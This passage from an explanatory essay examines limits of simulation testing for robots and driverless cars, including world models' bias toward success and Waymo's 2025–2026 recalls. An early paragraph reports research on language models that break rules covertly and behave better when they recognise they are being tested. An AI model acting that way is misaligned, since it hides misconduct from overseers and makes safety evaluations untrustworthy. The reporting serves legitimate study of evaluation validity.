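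A policy can also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen deliberately designed its diesel cars to do this. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars' software used signals such as steering wheel position to detect an emissions test, and turned on the full emission controls only then. A learned robot policy could develop a similar difference without anyone intending it. If its training data include both real and simulated images, it can learn a different behaviour for each, because the images look different.

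Engineers can check for this risk by training a separate network to tell simulated sensor data from real data. If that network succeeds, the policy also has enough information to treat the two differently, but real trials are needed to determine whether it does.

Language-model agents sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions rarer, so part of the improvement may come from the model recognising tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of this awareness made it misbehave more often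 in some tests.

### Whether world models remove the limit

A world model learns what can happen from recordings, so it needs no hand-written list of parameters. Street recordings can include wet leaves and workers with stop signs whether or not an engineer thought of them. This weakens the claim that a simulator cannot reproduce factors its designers overlooked.

World models can also recombine what they have learned. *M4World* (2026) trained a driving model on ordinary traffic, then adapted it with a few clips of a truck hauling trees. The adapted model could generate the truck in varied conditions, and training on the generated clips helped an object detector recognise such trucks more often. However, this method still required someone to notice the truck and collect the clips first.

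The main argument against world models as a remedy is that they generate what their training data make likely. Driving data come mostly from trips that ended safely, and even dangerous moments in them usually end without a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how this affects the models' predictions. The researchers gave three models an image from about half a second before a real crash, along with the path the camera car then took, and counted how often the generated video contained a collision. They also tested the models on safe clips from the same video collection.

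| Model | Collisions generated before 100 real crashes | Collisions generated in 50 safe clips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| New model, also trained on accident videos | 86% | 8% |

The crash failed to occur in Vista's and GEM's videos for several reasons. Most often, the camera car did not follow the path it had been given, for example because it stopped. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In one Vista video, an approaching van disappeared. A search that used either model as its simulator would have missed about nine in ten of these crashes, even though the danger was already in view half a second before the crash.

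The new model was trained on data that included 6,194 crash clips, with extra weight given to the parts of the image that showed other road users. It also did better than Vista in tests with a real research van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart. On images from six trials, taken while the dummy was crossing, the new model's predictions favoured braking over an alternative path every time, while Vista's did so in 30% of cases. Before the dummy started to cross, the new model's predictions favoured unnecessary braking in 10% of cases.

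This is good evidence that a world model can learn to predict crashes. However, the three models differ in more than their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos. The test crashes also came from the same collection as the training crashes, so we can infer little from the result about kinds of accidents that the collection doesn't contain.

False alarms would still far outnumber correct predictions of rare failures, as with imperfect AI judges. If the new model did equally well on the VZCrash events, of which about one in 5,100 was a confirmed crash, only about one in 480 of its predicted collisions would be real.

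Robot world models have a similar bias towards success. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations with robot actions altered so that they should fail, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. The generated video showed the failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of these cases, depending on the configuration (the failure-preservation score).

Further training on successful runs improved one model's ability to show completed tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. A larger version of the original model scored 12.8% on failure preservation, so more parameters did not help. The failure preservation percentages are consistent with 39 test cases per model, which would mean the further-trained model fell from 19 cases to 9.

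The score may not measure optimism alone. The larger model failed to preserve 87% of the failures, but it completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, so it is very unlikely to have shown success in that many altered ones. The judges compared each altered video with the unaltered one, so a model that doesn't respond to the changed action can score badly even if neither video shows success. This flaw is as serious for failure prediction as optimism, because such a simulator can't predict the consequences of the robot's actions.

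Developers have reduced the bias, as Tu and colleagues did with altered commands. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its model cut the average error in policies' success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, mainly by showing fewer failed grasps as successes. The paper measured that error against another simulator, not a real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model checked against real robots, came closer to the real success rates than an earlier model, but the paper still lists optimism about contact failures as unsolved.

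Making a model more pessimistic does not ensure that it can tell good actions from bad ones. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a model trained with every disturbed robot run labelled as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but it also rated successful actions as bad and was worse at distinguishing good actions from bad ones than a model trained with correct labels.

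Repair also requires a simulator to predict how a policy fails, not just whether it fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models and found that agreement on success rates did not guarantee agreement on the stage at which a policy fails or the conditions under which it starts to fail. An engineer might then repair the grasp when the real robot grasps the object successfully but drops it later.

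Some developers fill the gaps in their recordings with artificial data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) adds crashes from conventional simulators such as CARLA and videos from another generative model. The developers generated the videos from written prompts that combined weather, traffic, hazardous objects and other factors. The videos therefore depend again on a list of parameters that somebody had to write, and the crashes from CARLA carry over any errors in its physics.

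World models are therefore limited by what their training data contain rather than by what engineers thought to program. They can reproduce many situations that a hand-written simulator lacks, but their omissions are harder to find. An engineer can read through a conventional simulator's parameters and notice that brake delay is missing. A world model has no such list, and if a search never produces a certain accident, the engineer can't tell from that whether the accident is impossible or just absent from the training data. Developers could test this by leaving one known kind of accident out of training and checking whether the model can still generate it.

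## Failures of driverless cars on public roads

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tests heavily in simulation but filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. US law requires manufacturers, including Waymo, to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect. For a driverless car, the recall is usually a software update sent over the air, sometimes before the manufacturer files any paperwork.

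A recall alone doesn't show that simulation missed the fault. The situation may never have come up in simulation, or the simulator may have reproduced it wrongly. Engineers may instead have seen the failure in simulation and judged it acceptable, or tried to repair it and failed. Waymo's filings rarely show which of these happened. In its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction, Waymo left the cause field blank and did not mention simulation.

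### What Waymo tests in simulation

Waymo has published parts of its safety method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) treats simulation as one source of evidence for a release, alongside tests on closed tracks and public roads. Engineers can replay recorded drives with new software and change what the other road users do. Managers weigh all the evidence and don't base a release decision on a simulated result alone.

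*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) presents Waymo's most thoroughly described test. The test's scenarios come from crashes involving human drivers, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. In each, another road user creates a danger that requires urgent evasive action. Waymo compares its software's collisions and injury risk with those of a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger.

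None of the recalls discussed here involved that kind of emergency. For example, nobody swerved in front of the car that drove into flood water. A policy could pass every collision-avoidance scenario and still enter a closed lane, because that danger starts with the car's own decision. Waymo also simulates ordinary driving, but outsiders cannot check which scenarios those tests include.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates explorable scenes. Waymo's version produces matching camera images and laser-scanner data, and engineers can control it with driving commands, road layouts or written descriptions. The published examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential street. Waymo can therefore simulate events that its fleet has hardly ever recorded, but someone still has to specify them. The announcement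 included no figures on how often failures in generated scenes also happen in reality.

### Flood water and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted for 3,791 vehicles, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas.

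The car had detected the water, so the fault lay at least partly in how it responded. Waymo says the defect is limited to faster roads, where its cars "may slow but not stop". One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and the software weighed that risk against the danger of entering water whose depth it couldn't measure. If so, a simulator could have shown the car driving through the water while the cost function counted the run as a success. Alternatively, the simulated water may never have made a car lose control. Waymo's world model could generate a flooded street two months earlier, but that doesn't show that anyone had tested the car's decision not to stop.

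Waymo first responded by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restricts the environment parameters φ and leaves the policy parameters θ unchanged. It works only if the forecasts and maps identify a flooded road before a car reaches it. NHTSA treated the measure as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one.

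Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, one of two it filed on 19 November 2026, also followed a crash in which the car had recognised what was in front of it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the crash, which happened on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the software had not retained the officer's command while the officer was out of sight, and that Waymo linked no other collision to this fault.

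A test that finds this failure has to combine an officer's signal with something that later blocks the car's view of the officer. If 1% of simulated junctions had an officer and 1% had a blocked view at the wrong moment, independent sampling would combine them about once in 10,000 junctions. The car's first stop shows that the software could handle officers in principle. It is unknown whether Waymo had ever simulated an officer disappearing from view.

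*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says each of the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure probably comes from an earlier recall in June, which covered 3,871 vehicles.

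### Closed freeway lanes

The June recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May.

Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A simulated closure on an otherwise empty road can reveal the first fault, but revealing the second requires a scenario with another hazard that the car might drive between the cones to avoid.

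Twelve of the 13 incidents fell on two days. All the cars run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next can too. The incidents are therefore not independent, and a large number of incident-free freeway miles does not establish a low failure rate by the 3/N rule. The relevant count for this kind of fault is the number of different closures, and a million miles may include only a few unusual ones.

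Waymo tried several remedies in 2026, and incidents followed three of them:

| Measure | Date | Incidents that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary freeway restrictions, then operational changes | from 20 April | 7 cars on 18 May |
| New software on all driverless cars | 16 to 29 June | 8 incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Changes to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 6 November | 3 cars on 9 November |

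The autumn figures come from the November filing on closed lanes, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo says none of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

The November freeway recall therefore followed a remedy that had not solved the problem. The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority, but cars were driving into closed lanes again about three months later. It is less clear whether the same fault returned. The November recall also covers the sixth generation of Waymo's system, which the June recall did not. Tiền Phong reports that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures in the first eight incidents, so some may have looked different from those in spring. The repair may have worked for the 13 known cases without generalising. It may also have made such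 incidents rarer without ending them, but showing this would require a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly.

Another incident shows that such a failure may have little to do with physics. California's highway police sometimes slow all traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves across every lane with its lights on. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that drivers have to stay behind the patrol car. A Waymo tried to overtake, and according to Rivers it briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The right response depends on what the manoeuvre means, as it does with a road worker's stop sign.

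In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. As with the floods, the company stopped its cars from driving in these conditions while it worked on the driving policy.

### School buses as a test of repair

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus, as NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) recounts. Waymo first said that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school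 buses?*

The recall filing of December 2025 describes a different fault, and it traces that fault to a software change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this sequence:

1. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept cars from obstructing public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
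3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way.
4. It then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the new release, so testing either part alone might have shown nothing wrong. A regression suite should catch such a fault if it includes a stopped school bus and runs long enough for the car to stop waiting. Waymo does not say whether it had such a test. If it did, the simulated bus may have moved in ways that never triggered the wrong prediction, or someone may have seen the behaviour and accepted it. A rise in the number of school buses its cars passed on real roads exposed the problem.

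Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and wrote a correction that stops the software from prioritizing "don't obstruct" over "stay stopped". Waymo installed the correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls "successful validation". The company knew of no collisions and attributed 12 citations to the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had issued its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). That left at least eight violations, beyond the 12, to explain. The cars may have been passing school buses for more than one reason. If so, correcting one of them could not have been enough. The update also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which Waymo did not specify.

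BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five violations after Waymo had assured it of a fix. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, a formal check of whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency did so because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is also investigating the cars' behaviour around school buses.

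The repair may have helped even though most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and roughly 38 school weeks passed between then and the query. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, about as many would have happened after the update as before it. Waymo's fleet also grew during that time, so its cars met more buses.

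Even so, the incidents show that the validation in November 2025 did not establish that the cars would reliably stay stopped. It may have covered too few situations, reproduced them badly, or allowed some violations. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quotes Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, as saying that the update had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers". If the threshold J* is better-than-human performance, a car that occasionally passes a school bus illegally can count as repaired. The Austin schools evidently applied a stricter threshold, since they asked Waymo to stay off the roads at drop-off and pick-up times until it had solved the problem.

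Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. In November 2025, its cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin alone. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 in the 20 or so school weeks from April to early November 2026. If the district kept issuing citations and the cars kept driving at school times, violations clearly fell. The dates suggest that much of the improvement came from changes made after the original remedy, although Waymo did not identify them in its statement.

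### A power cut that slowed a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the stoppages to the cars' inability to drive without working signals.

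Waymo gave a different explanation three days after the power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the cut. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waits for remote help can grow suddenly when cars send requests faster than workers can answer them. If 40 workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 80 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, a car seldom waits long. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after 15 minutes a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits almost four minutes.

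If Waymo's account is right, it deliberately designed its cars to ask for confirmation, which works well for a single car at a broken traffic light. Testing one car alone would not have revealed the problem, just as testing one rooftop solar system would not have revealed Germany's. Waymo has not said whether it had simulated the whole fleet and its remote staff during a city-wide power cut. The company announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

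The same bottleneck could matter on freeways. The June remedy for construction zones included more remote assistance for cars that had entered one. Seven cars had entered one on 18 May.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

A list of failures is weak evidence of how safe the cars are overall, because it leaves out the millions of miles on which nothing went wrong. Waymo calculated in late 2025 that, in the cities where it operates, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to NPR. Rivers cites a newer claim, from September 2026, of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

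These are the company's own calculations, but outsiders can check part of them because Waymo also has to report crashes to NHTSA. NPR mentions supporting analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI. Timothy B. Lee runs the newsletter and also wrote an analysis of Waymo's crashes for Ars Technica in March 2025, so the two may be a single check. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reduction was almost as large compared with drivers of recent car models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

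Other objections are stronger. People often don't report minor crashes, so the human rate for those is partly an estimate. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. When it withdraws them from flood-prone roads or freeways, its record no longer includes some of the hardest conditions, which human drivers still face.

There is less evidence on deaths. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, showing that a fleet does better would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Driving that far would take almost three years at the rate NHTSA reported in late 2025, two million miles a week.

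These rates include only crashes, which is their main weakness for judging simulation. They leave out the 12 cited school-bus violations and the 11 incidents in closed lanes. An overall rate can also hide a situation in which the car is worse than a human driver. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers would have 100 serious crashes in ordinary traffic and one at lane closures, while driverless cars would have five in ordinary traffic and three at lane closures. The driverless cars would then have 92% fewer serious crashes in total, but three times as many at lane closures.

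Simulation is also used to compare driverless cars with human drivers in individual crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Motor1 reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph and hit the child at a much lower speed than an attentive human driver would have. The human driver's impact speed is a model's estimate, which depends on the initial speed the model assumes. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child.
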